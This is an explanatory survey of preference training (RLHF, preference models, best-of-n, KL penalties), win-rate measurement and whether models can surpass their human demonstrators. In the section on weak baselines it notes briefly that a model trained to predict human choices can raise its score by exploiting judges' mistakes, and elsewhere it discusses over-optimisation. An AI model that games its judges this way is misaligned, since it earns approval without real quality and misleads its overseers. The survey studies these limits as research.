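# Can models trained on human preferences produce better work than the human demonstrations they learned from?

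## Demonstrations, preference models and win rates

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, which makes its output fluent but does not make it good at following requests. They then adapt it with help from people, some of whom write examples of good output for the model to imitate, while others compare pairs of the model's own outputs and choose the better one. Since 2020, several laboratories have reported that people prefer the output of models trained this way to the human-written examples the models learned from. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported this result for short summaries of Reddit posts.

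A *demonstration* is an output that a person writes as an example for a model to imitate. A *reference* is the human-written output that judges compare with the model's. *Labellers* are people paid to choose between outputs or rate them. The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs. The *preference model*, which many papers call a reward model, only scores them.

References are often, but not always, demonstrations. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to answer questions using a text-based web browser. They compared its answers with their demonstrators' answers, and separately with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which were not written as demonstrations for the model.

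### The Llama 2 argument

Touvron, Martin and colleagues at Meta (2023) explained in *LLAMA 2* why they thought a model could do better than the people it imitates, though on the face of it an imitator should not. They wrote that supervised data, meaning demonstrations, "may no longer be the gold standard". Many of them had begun the project preferring demonstrations, because these carry a denser signal and reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability.

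Touvron and colleagues note that even proficient annotators write unevenly. A model that imitates their examples learns to reproduce the bad ones as well as the good, and its performance is limited by that of the most skilled annotators. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two texts than when they write one. A preference model trained on their choices therefore quickly learns to give low scores to the worst kinds of answer, and further training makes those answers rarer. The language model may also produce an answer that even the best annotator would not have written but can still recognise as the better of two. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, which most people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists.

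Cutting out the worst answers raises the average, even if no answer beats the best human one. Surpassing the best human writer also requires judges who can recognise quality that they could not produce themselves. The art comparison bears only on this more ambitious claim, and it is an analogy rather than measured evidence.

The Llama 2 paper contains little direct evidence. The team examined 180 examples by hand and were surprised to find that the model's outputs were often competitive with what annotators had written. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 and focused on comparisons, gathering more than a million. But the outputs they examined came from a model trained only on demonstrations, so this check cannot show what the comparisons added. Their large human evaluation, on about 4,000 prompts, compared Llama 2-Chat with other models, not with human writers. They cited other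 papers for the claim that language models surpass annotators at some tasks.

Later surveys repeat the premise that comparing responses is easier than writing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents preference data as a practical route to "super-demonstrator performance". In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) say that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. But the time saved can be modest. Nakano and colleagues' labellers, who had to check claims against sources, took about 15 minutes on average for a demonstration and about 10 for a comparison.

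Since then, researchers have looked for training signals further removed from demonstrations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes evaluators that reuse human judgments across many outputs, and rewards that come from the model itself or from observable consequences in an environment.

### From demonstrations to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT models are a convenient example of the standard training method because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) gives the size of each dataset. About 40 contractors did the human work.

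The recipe begins with *supervised fine-tuning*. Labellers wrote demonstrations, and this step used about 13,000 training prompts. Training then adjusted the model's parameters to make the demonstrated text more probable. Stiennon and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this objective. It doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model towards every demonstration, including the poor ones.

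Labellers then compared outputs for about 33,000 prompts, ranking between four and nine per prompt from best to worst. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. For Llama 2, Meta used a simpler format in which the annotator wrote a prompt, chose between two responses and marked how strong the preference was.

The preference model learns from these pairs. Developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the score. They train it to minimise this loss:

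$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the output the labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. D is the dataset of these choices, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The score of output y for prompt x is r_θ(x, y), where θ is the set of trainable parameters. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability.

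The formula rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score, and that the probability that one output beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. If the preference model gives both outputs the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss for that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 if the model scores the labeller's choice 1 point higher than the other output, and rises to 1.31 if it scores that choice 1 point lower. Training therefore moves the scores towards the labellers' ranking, and moves them most for pairs where the model scored the rejected output much higher.

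Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary and can be set to allow a comparison with people. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0, and the InstructGPT team did the same with its labellers' demonstrations. If a policy's outputs average above 0, the preference model scores them higher than the human writing.

That estimate is rough. On held-out comparisons of helpfulness, Touvron and colleagues found that their helpfulness model picked the annotator's choice 63.2% of the time. The figure was 80.7% where the annotator had marked the choice "significantly better", and 54.7%, close to chance, where the annotator saw a negligible difference or was unsure.

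In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the policy starts as a copy of the imitation model. It generates an output for a prompt, the preference model scores the output, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This is usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. This stage of InstructGPT's training used about 31,000 prompts, which needed no human labels.

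Maximising the raw score would be risky, since the preference model has seen only certain kinds of output and its scores for anything stranger may mean little. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained the policy on an adjusted reward:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The numerator is the probability that the policy in training, with parameters φ, assigns to output y given prompt x. The denominator is the probability that the original imitation model assigns to the same output. The number β controls how much the score falls as the policy moves away from the imitation model. If training has made an output 1,000 times as likely, the logarithm of the ratio is about 6.9. With β at 0.05, the value in the main summarisation runs, this deducts about 0.35 points from the score. The average log ratio over the policy's outputs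 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so researchers call the deduction a KL penalty. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing into a single way of answering, and it keeps outputs close to the kind that the preference model saw in training.

The penalty also affects whether a model can surpass its demonstrators. Liu and colleagues give the policy that would maximise this objective exactly. It multiplies the imitation model's probability for each output by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. An output with zero probability under the imitation model would stay at zero, so in this idealised case preference training only reweights what the imitation model could already produce. The policy can surpass the best demonstrator only if the imitation model could already produce better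 answers than that demonstrator's, however rarely.

*Best-of-n* does the reweighting without further training. The system draws n outputs from the policy and keeps the one that the preference model scores highest. Nakano and colleagues used 4, 16 or 64 draws, which takes more computation for every question. Meta's team fine-tuned Llama 2 on its own highest-scoring outputs, which served as demonstrations. Their earlier rounds of RLHF used only this method, and they added PPO later. Direct preference optimisation, a newer alternative, fits the policy directly to the labellers' choices without a separate preference model.

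### From a score difference to a win rate

The sigmoid turns a score difference into a predicted *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which judges would prefer one output to the other. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) convert the same scores to the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. For a preference model trained only on helpfulness data, they found that predicted win rates matched their labellers' choices very well on outputs like those in the training data, but became unreliable as RLHF pushed scores much higher.

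The conversion also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give this example in *Preference learning made easy* and note that real preferences need not follow the rule. A predicted win rate therefore can't replace asking people to compare the outputs.

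Zhang and Ranganath define a win rate as the probability that a judge prefers the model's output to a competing output, averaged over prompts and over both sets of outputs. They prove that any evaluation consistent with both the judges' preferences and how often each output occurs must be a win rate, or a variant that first applies an increasing function to the preference probabilities. The same model can therefore get a different win rate if the prompts, the competing outputs or the judges change.

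A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model and a human writer are equally good, and in 100 comparisons the model wins 40, the human wins 40 and 20 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, both score 50%. Under this rule, 50% always marks parity, because a side can reach it only by winning as often as it loses. If ties count as full wins for the model, it scores 60%, but the human would also score 60% if ties were counted that way for them, so the figure doesn't show that the model is better. When the two sides are equally good, a "wins or ties" rate is 50% plus half the share of ties.

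The rules can give very different results in practice. When human raters compared the largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT, the Llama model won 36% of the comparisons and tied 31.5%, which leaves 32.5% losses.

| Treatment of ties | Two equals (40 wins, 40 losses, 20 ties) | Llama 2-Chat against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 50% | 51.8% |
| Left out | 50% | 52.6% |
| Counted as wins | 60% | 67.5% |
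| Counted as losses | 40% | 36% |

All these conventions for ties are in use. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win. Touvron and colleagues left ties out when GPT-4 was the judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with experienced professionals and reported that the best model won or tied 47.6% of the time. That figure credits every tie to the model and is still below 50%, so the professionals were ahead under any of the rules. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also counts a tie as a full success. It calls the rule conservative because the rule gives no partial credit, but the rule is generous as a test of parity with the expert.

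The 50% threshold matters most when a model's output is compared with a human demonstration. Nakano and colleagues would not expect a model to win more than 50% of comparisons with its demonstrators through imitation alone, so they take a higher win rate as a sign that human feedback was essential. They add that imitation might still exceed 50% by producing a less noisy version of what the demonstrators do.

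### Blinding, order and agreement

A win rate is informative only if judges respond to the text rather than its origin. Researchers remove labels, but style can still reveal the source. Patwardhan and colleagues noted that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Nakano and colleagues stripped the citations from their model's answers before comparing them with Reddit answers, which rarely have any. They still thought the styles differed enough to weaken the blinding. They had more trust in the comparison with their demonstrators, who had used the same browser as the model and wrote in a similar style.

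Judges may also favour whichever text they see first. The remedy is to randomise the order, as Touvron and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 as the judge.

Agreement between judges roughly indicates how noisy their choices are. With two options, choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time in the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, 73% in WebGPT and 72.6% for InstructGPT, while the professionals who graded GDPval agreed 71% of the time. Bai and colleagues, who did not select crowdworkers by agreement, found only about 63% agreement between those workers and their own researchers.

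Disagreement at this level between judges limits how high a win rate can go. Suppose every judge had the same independent chance of picking the output that most judges would pick. Agreement of 73% would put that chance at about 84%, so even a model whose output most judges preferred on every prompt would win only about 84% of individual comparisons. In the summarisation work, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

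High agreement shows that judges are consistent, but not that they are right, since two labellers who both favour the more impressive-looking answer will agree even when it is worse. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only helpful and honest responses, but the crowdworkers still often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

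## What "better than the humans" can mean

Even a carefully measured win rate answers a narrow question: how often do these judges prefer the model's outputs to these particular human ones? People who call a model "better than humans" usually mean more than that. The phrase has at least five senses, each with its own test:

- *Preferred to a typical demonstration.* Labellers like those who supplied the training comparisons choose the model's output over an ordinary demonstration more than half the time, with a tie counting as half a win.
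- *Preferred to the best human attempt, or to a professional's.* The model also wins more than half the time against the strongest of several human attempts, or against someone who does the task for a living.
- *Preferred by more expert judges, or after checking.* The model still wins when the judges know the subject well or have had time to verify what they read.
- *More often correct or more effective.* The model's answers match the known right answer more often than people's answers do, or lead to better results when someone acts on them.
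- *Better in ways no human judge can recognise.* A later result shows that the model's output was superior, although no expert who examined it beforehand could see the advantage.

The usual win rate measures how often labellers prefer the model's output to a typical demonstration. A win rate can also test claims about professionals or expert judges, but researchers then have to recruit them, as GDPval did. A model that wins among general readers may lose among experts. Testing a claim about correctness requires an answer key or a measured result.

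Whether a model outperforms humans can depend on which human text it is compared with. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) studied two standard datasets whose reference summaries came from news websites. One used the bullet points that accompanied each article, and the other used the bold text at its start. Annotators rated 37% of the references in the second dataset as faithful to the article, against 97% of the summaries by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The researchers also paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles from the two datasets. The model's summaries were clearly better than the typical reference, but annotators rated them as roughly equal to the freelancers' summaries.

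The model and the freelancers were roughly equal only on average, because some annotators consistently preferred the model's work and others consistently preferred the freelancers'.

### What a 60% win rate implies

A worked example shows how far a win over one person is from a win over the best person. Suppose that every output has a single true quality. On any prompt, the quality of human outputs follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1. The model's outputs have the same spread, but their average is higher by d. The gap between one model output and one human output then has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2, so

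$$P(\text{model beats one person}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A 60% win rate requires d/√2 to be 0.253, which makes d about 0.36 standard deviations. The model's average output would be better than about 64% of human outputs.

To beat the best of five people, the model has to beat all five on the same prompt. If its output lies z standard deviations above the model's own average, each person does worse with probability Φ(z + d), and all five do worse with probability Φ(z + d)⁵. Averaging over the model's good and bad outputs gives

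$$P(\text{model beats the best of five}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \varphi(z)\,\Phi(z+d)^5\,dz$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. If d is 0, the model is in effect a sixth person and comes first one time in six, or 17%. If d is 0.36, the figure rises to 25%. A model that beats a random person three times in five therefore loses to the best of five people three times in four. To draw level with the best of five, it would need a d of about 1.15, which corresponds to a 79% win rate against one person.

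These results depend on the assumption of equal spread. Very different models can have the same 60% win rate:

| Model | Against one person | Against the best of five |
|---|---|---|
| As variable as people, 0.36 standard deviations better on average | 60% | 25% |
| Perfectly consistent, always better than 60% of human outputs | 60% | 8% |
| Wins 90% of the time on two-thirds of prompts, never on the rest | 60% | 47% |

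The consistent model never produces outstanding work, and it wins because people sometimes write badly. Its chance of beating five people at once is only 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The more modest gain in the Llama 2 argument is of this kind, because it comes from cutting out the worst answers.

The uneven model is about 1.8 standard deviations better than people on two-thirds of prompts, where it beats the best of five human attempts 71% of the time. On the remaining third it loses to everyone. Someone who can tell in advance which prompts it handles well will find it far more useful than the consistent model, but someone who can't will get a bad answer one time in three. Researchers can tell an uneven model from a consistent one by reporting win rates separately for different kinds of prompt and collecting several human attempts at each prompt.

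Noisy judging pulls every win rate towards 50%. If judges pick the output that most judges would prefer about 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, an observed win rate of 60% means the model had the more popular output on about 65% of prompts. The underlying advantage is then somewhat larger than 0.36.

Comparing outputs is also different from comparing people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system and a large sample of adults the same tasks and reporting the percentage of people the system outperforms. In the example with equal spread, that percentage depends on why human outputs vary. If people differ in skill and each performs at a constant level, the model's average beats about 64% of them. If everyone is equally skilled and only the quality of their attempts varies, the model's long-run average beats everyone's. The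 model's win rate against a random human attempt is 60% in both cases.

### Correct answers, real effects and hidden quality

A preferred answer can be wrong, so a claim about correctness or usefulness needs evidence beyond the judges' choices. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, distinguish human "prejudgement" from rewards grounded in consequences. Grounded rewards can still come from people. Someone who eats a cake and says it tasted good is reporting a result of using the recipe, whereas an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it is prejudging the cake.

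Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human prejudgement usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because an agent cannot discover strategies that its raters underappreciate. That ceiling depends on what raters can recognise rather than what they can write, so a model could still surpass its demonstrators. The claim is a little too strong, because a virtue that raters don't recognise could become more common if it tends to accompany something they like. But training would not select for that virtue, and the raters' choices would not show that it had appeared.

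A win rate alone cannot establish that a model is better in ways no judge can recognise. If judges can't detect an advantage, they make the same choices whether or not it exists, so the win rate is the same. Zhang and Ranganath similarly conclude from the structure of the data that any standard of quality other than the judges' choices has to come from an outside assumption, such as that the judges are usually right.

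In chess, game results are better evidence that a program surpasses humans than people's approval of its moves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) points out that people can easily see whether a program won a game, but can't determine whether an individual move was correct.

Where no result is available to check a model against, Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions in its answers. If a chess position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating the board should not change either player's chances. They tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human, on 200,000 such positions. On a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. In each of those cases, at least one evaluation must be wrong, even if no human can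 tell which. Consistent evaluations would not show that a model is right, because it can be consistent and still mistaken. The method also needs rules as exact as the symmetries of a chessboard, and few such rules apply to a summary or an essay, which also has no final score.

Some tasks have no right answer, although a benchmark may assign one. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) recruited 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as moral judgement, irony and social reasoning. Each question had one official answer, and people's responses agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about whether a remark was supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. One remark was officially labelled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average.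 A model that beats people on such a test has predicted the label-writers' opinions better than other people did. This doesn't show that the model is correct more often. Ying and colleagues exempt tasks with a real standard of correctness, such as proving theorems, where copying human errors would be a defect.

### What a labeller's choice counts for

Whether a labeller's preference can be mistaken depends on what it is supposed to contribute. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers' choices. In the *extension* model, labellers stand in for the developers, who lack the time to judge every output themselves. In the *evidence* model, labellers supply independent information about a fact, or about what a community believes or values. In the *authority* model, their choices count because of who they are, much as a legislature's vote counts even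 if the losing side had better arguments.

Coyne places InstructGPT under extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and in choosing labellers they favoured applicants who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. The earlier summarisation study also belongs there, because it aimed for summaries "as good as possible, according to our judgments". A win rate from either project is best read as a measure of how well the model met the researchers' standard, as judged by people chosen partly because they shared it. Coyne puts the work of Bai and colleagues under evidence, because they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped that a varied crowd would be wise.

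Suppose labellers compare two answers to a factual question, the correct dose of a medicine, and 60% prefer the model's. If their choices are evidence, the 60% is a weak reason to believe the model, and a reliable medical source can overturn it. The extension model gives the same result if the developers want accuracy, because the labellers are then trying to track the same external fact. If the developers only want answers that sound confident, the labellers may apply the standard perfectly and still choose a dangerous dose. Authority has no role in settling the dose, since no vote can make it safe, but it could help settle how a model should behave on a disputed subject. Coyne's example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Who won is a fact, but Coyne argues that the decision to refuse calls for democratic input.

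Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the model's poem to a human poet's. On the extension model, the model's poem is closer to what the developer wants. Coyne thinks the extension model suits matters of style, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products write. If the labellers' choices are instead evidence of literary merit, the majority can be wrong, and experienced readers of poetry may be better judges than a crowd. If the choices are evidence of popular taste, the result works like an opinion poll and misleads mainly when the sample is unrepresentative.

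Authority matters most for the poem. If readers are entitled to decide which poem a public monument should carry, their choice partly settles which poem is better for that purpose. A critic could still argue that they chose badly, but couldn't show that they had misread some independent measurement. Paid labellers usually lack this authority. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has no authority over a model's behaviour, and that a group could acquire it only if the group was either randomly chosen or representative, and the developer accepted its decisions. InstructGPT's contractors do not meet these conditions.

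Disagreement among labellers also means something different under the three models. It usually indicates error when labellers are judging a fact, and a majority vote can help, but when they are reporting a population's tastes, disagreement is part of the finding and a majority vote hides it. Removing labellers who disagree with the researchers makes sense under extension but defeats the purpose of a representative sample.

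Real instructions often mix these roles. InstructGPT's labellers had to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that this wording doesn't make clear whether labellers should apply company policy, their own views or the community's. A single preference can then combine judgements of fact and taste. Coyne recommends collecting judgements of different qualities separately. That would also make it easier to interpret claims that a model is better, since its style could be better while its accuracy is worse.

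### Weak baselines and the word "superhuman"

Researchers argued about the same ambiguity before preference training became common. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines claims that language systems had overtaken people on reading and comprehension tests. On SuperGLUE, a set of ten such tasks, the best systems beat the human score on six.

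The human scores were weak baselines. On one yes-or-no question task, people answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test the systems took. Workers on another task earned an average of $3.60 an hour. Some official answers were also wrong. For one question about what affects a moving object's motion, the answer key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A system can learn quirks like that from the training examples, while a careful person will lose a point. Declerck and colleagues contrast these comparisons with chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov.

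The systems in that study are long out of date, but poor reporting has persisted. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks in a widely used toolkit for testing models that interpret images. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit for test-takers, and one stated the resolution of their screens. Readers of the other reports can't tell whether the people tested had a fair chance.

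Whether a model counts as better than humans also depends on the choice of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that whoever claims the model is better usually chooses the tasks. The paper adds that this gives one party too much control but does not make the result false.

A fair baseline also has to match the claim. For claims about people in general, Burnell and colleagues recommend a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They take a score at the 99th percentile as a sign that a system can match almost anyone in the sample. Beating the sample's highest score would be a somewhat stronger test, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

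*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, sets a more demanding standard. Its 24 human participants had relevant research experience, and the organisers paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, with the same budgets of time and computing power, and the best attempt became the baseline. How hard this baseline is to beat still depends on how many people attempt the task. In the normal-distribution example, the model with a 60% win rate against one person beats the best of two people 44% of the time and the best of five 25% of the time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) sets a higher standard still, reserving "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

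Other critics object to testing AI alone against people alone. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, argue that such tests steer developers towards replacing workers. They would put more effort into measuring what people and AI achieve together, and cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate could leave the human-AI team worse off. They would still keep standalone tests to answer a different question. Comparing a model with its demonstrators requires a standalone test, because a team's success would not show whether the model alone could surpass them.

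*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that human baselines matter little for reaching superhuman ability. A system with a well-defined objective can improve by playing against itself, without imitating anyone. This works well for chess, but less well for a model whose objective is a prediction of human choices, because such a model can raise its score by exploiting the judges' mistakes.

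A better reply to the critics is that a weak baseline narrows a claim without refuting it. Declerck and colleagues themselves accept that their evidence doesn't show humans were still ahead. If the question is whether a model can surpass the people it learned from, those people are the right baseline, even if they were hurried, poorly paid or not very good at the task.

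## Theory: how a policy can pass the people it learned from

A policy that only imitates has a natural ceiling of a 50% win rate against its demonstrators. If it copies them perfectly, it produces every possible answer to a prompt exactly as often as they do. Its answer and a new human demonstration are then two draws from the same distribution, so neither is more likely to be better.

Such a copy can't beat the best demonstrator either. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a policy that copies a group of experts who contribute equally. Its average quality is the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best expert's.

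In practice, policies trained to imitate often perform worse than their demonstrators. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) found that plain imitation scored below the average demonstration in six of nine simulated robot and Atari tasks. To pass its demonstrators, a policy has to produce their better answers more often than they do, or produce answers that they would not.

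### Selecting from several drafts

Suppose a policy perfectly copies the distribution of human answers, and a perfect judge keeps the best of n answers drawn from it. A fresh human answer comes from the same distribution, so each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best. The human answer is therefore the best with probability 1/(n + 1), and the answer the judge kept is the best with probability n/(n + 1).

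The same result follows from an integral. Let u be the share of human answers that the selected draw beats. A single draw has a u below any given value v with probability v, so the best of n draws does with probability vⁿ. The density of u is therefore nuⁿ⁻¹, and

$$P(\text{best of } n \text{ beats one person}) = \int_0^1 u\cdot n u^{n-1}\,du = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

The selected draw has an 80% chance of beating one person's work with 4 draws, 94% with 16 and 98.5% with 64. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter if there are no exact ties. By the same reasoning, the selected draw from n draws beats the best of m people with probability n/(n+m). Against five people, that is 44% with 4 draws and 93% with 64.

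Each draft is still no better than a typical demonstration. If a demonstrator also wrote n drafts and had the same judge pick the best, the win rate would return to 50%. But a model can write n drafts much faster than a person can.

Real judges make mistakes. Suppose quality Q follows a standard normal distribution, and the judge's score is

$$S = \rho Q + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,E$$

where E is independent noise, also standard normal, and ρ is the correlation between score and quality. Let M_n be the highest of the n scores. The quality of the draw with that score has an average of ρM_n and a variance of 1 − ρ². A human answer has an average quality of 0 and a variance of 1. The difference between the two therefore has an average of ρM_n and a variance of 2 − ρ², which gives

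$$P(\text{selected draw beats one person}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{\rho M_n}{\sqrt{2-\rho^2}}\right)\right]$$

Setting the correlation ρ to 1 recovers n/(n+1), and setting it to 0 gives 50%. The judge would rank two random outputs correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation of score with quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
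| 1 | 100% | 80% | 94% | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 74% | 87% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 65% | 74% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Even a judge that ranks only three pairs in five correctly helps. When it picks from four drafts by a policy that copies people perfectly, the win rate against the human demonstrations rises from 50% to 59%. But a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality needs about 50 drafts to match what a perfect judge achieves with 4. Its scores also overstate the gain. The draft it picks from 64 scores 2.3 standard deviations above average, but its quality is only about 1.2 above.

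These figures are idealised. Nakano and colleagues' best-of-64 model won 56% of comparisons with its demonstrators, far below 98.5%. A gap is expected because their policy was an imperfect copy, their preference model was an imperfect judge, and their labellers' choices were noisy. The table also assumes that the correlation holds among the highest scores. If it fails there, further selection can make the output worse, a problem called over-optimisation.

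RLHF applies a gradual version of the same selection by reweighting outputs by e^(r/β). If the score r equals quality, and quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, average quality rises by 1/β standard deviations. With β at 1, the policy's output would beat a random demonstration 76% of the time.

### Cancelling independent errors

A policy can also pass its demonstrators without any judge. Suppose chess players find the best move in some position 40% of the time, and spread their other choices evenly over six different mistakes. A policy that copies them perfectly also finds the best move 40% of the time. But each mistake is played only 10% of the time, so a policy that always plays the most common move plays the best move every time.

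Developers can lower a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its choices are. At a temperature of 1, the model samples each option according to its learned probability. Near 0, it almost always takes the most probable option. Zhang and colleagues show that choosing at a low temperature amounts to taking a majority vote among the experts in the training data. They prove that a policy trained on one expert who makes random mistakes will surpass that expert at a low enough temperature. They also prove that a policy trained on several experts, who each play perfectly in some situations and at random in the rest, will surpass all of them if the test covers more than one expert's speciality.

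The researchers tested the idea on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained small language models to predict the text of game records, limiting each model to games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models never saw the board, the players' ratings or the rules. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. At a temperature of 1, they did not surpass the players they had learned from.

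The gain came mostly from a small number of positions. For the model with the 1000 cutoff, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points in the average position, but by more than 5 in some. That fits the idea that the vote removes occasional blunders. The model also played Stockfish's top move 30% of the time, up from 23%.

The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these players' mistakes were too similar to cancel out. The researchers found that the stronger groups' moves varied less, though they could measure this only in positions that came up often, such as openings. The explanation is plausible, but three datasets are too few to establish it.

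Voting can amplify mistakes that many voters share. If 45% of players fall for the same trap and 40% see the right move, a policy that picks the most common move falls for the trap every time. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this limit with simulated experts who wrote sentences about a fictional world. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts but their errors were independent, a model trained on sentences from 100 of them answered over 80% of questions correctly. The right answer got only about a fifth of the votes, but that was usually enough because the wrong votes were scattered over many alternatives.

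Abreu and colleagues describe two further ways imitation can succeed where a simple vote fails. If experts write more often about what they know, the training data give the best-informed people the most weight on each subject. With enough such experts, a model reached high accuracy even though none of them knew more than a tenth of the facts. A model may also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows the town where someone was born and another knows which country that town is in, a model trained on both could name the country of birth even though neither expert could.

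These results make it harder to claim that a model needed human preferences to pass its demonstrators. The chess models support Nakano and colleagues' caveat that an imitator might exceed a 50% win rate by being less noisy than the people it copies. Even the 60% win rate of the perfectly consistent model in the earlier example could come from cancelling errors alone. To credit preferences with the improvement, researchers have to compare the preference-trained policy with both the human writers and the imitation policy at its best temperature.

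Voting probably helps less with open-ended writing than with chess, because players who see the best move all choose it, while two good essays rarely share a sentence. Zhang and colleagues also found gains at low temperature on a reading test whose answers were short phrases taken from a passage. They stress that their results show only that errors were removed, and give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

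### Extrapolating from rankings

In principle, a learner that can work out from rankings why one demonstration is better than another can aim for something better than all of them. Researchers developed this idea with robots and video games before applying it to language. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses demonstrations to infer a reward function, a rule that scores each situation, and then trains a policy to maximise that reward rather than copy the demonstrator's actions.

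Brown and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the new policy to beat the average demonstration:

$$J(\pi^*\mid R^*) - J(\mathcal{D}\mid R^*) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

R* is the true reward function, which the learner has no access to, and J is the average total true reward that a policy or set of demonstrations earns. The left side is the gap in J between the best possible policy, π*, and the demonstrations, 𝒟. On the right, ‖ε‖_∞ is the learned reward function's largest error in any situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features of each situation, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The term ε_Φ is the largest difference between the best policy's total and the learned policy's total on any one feature.

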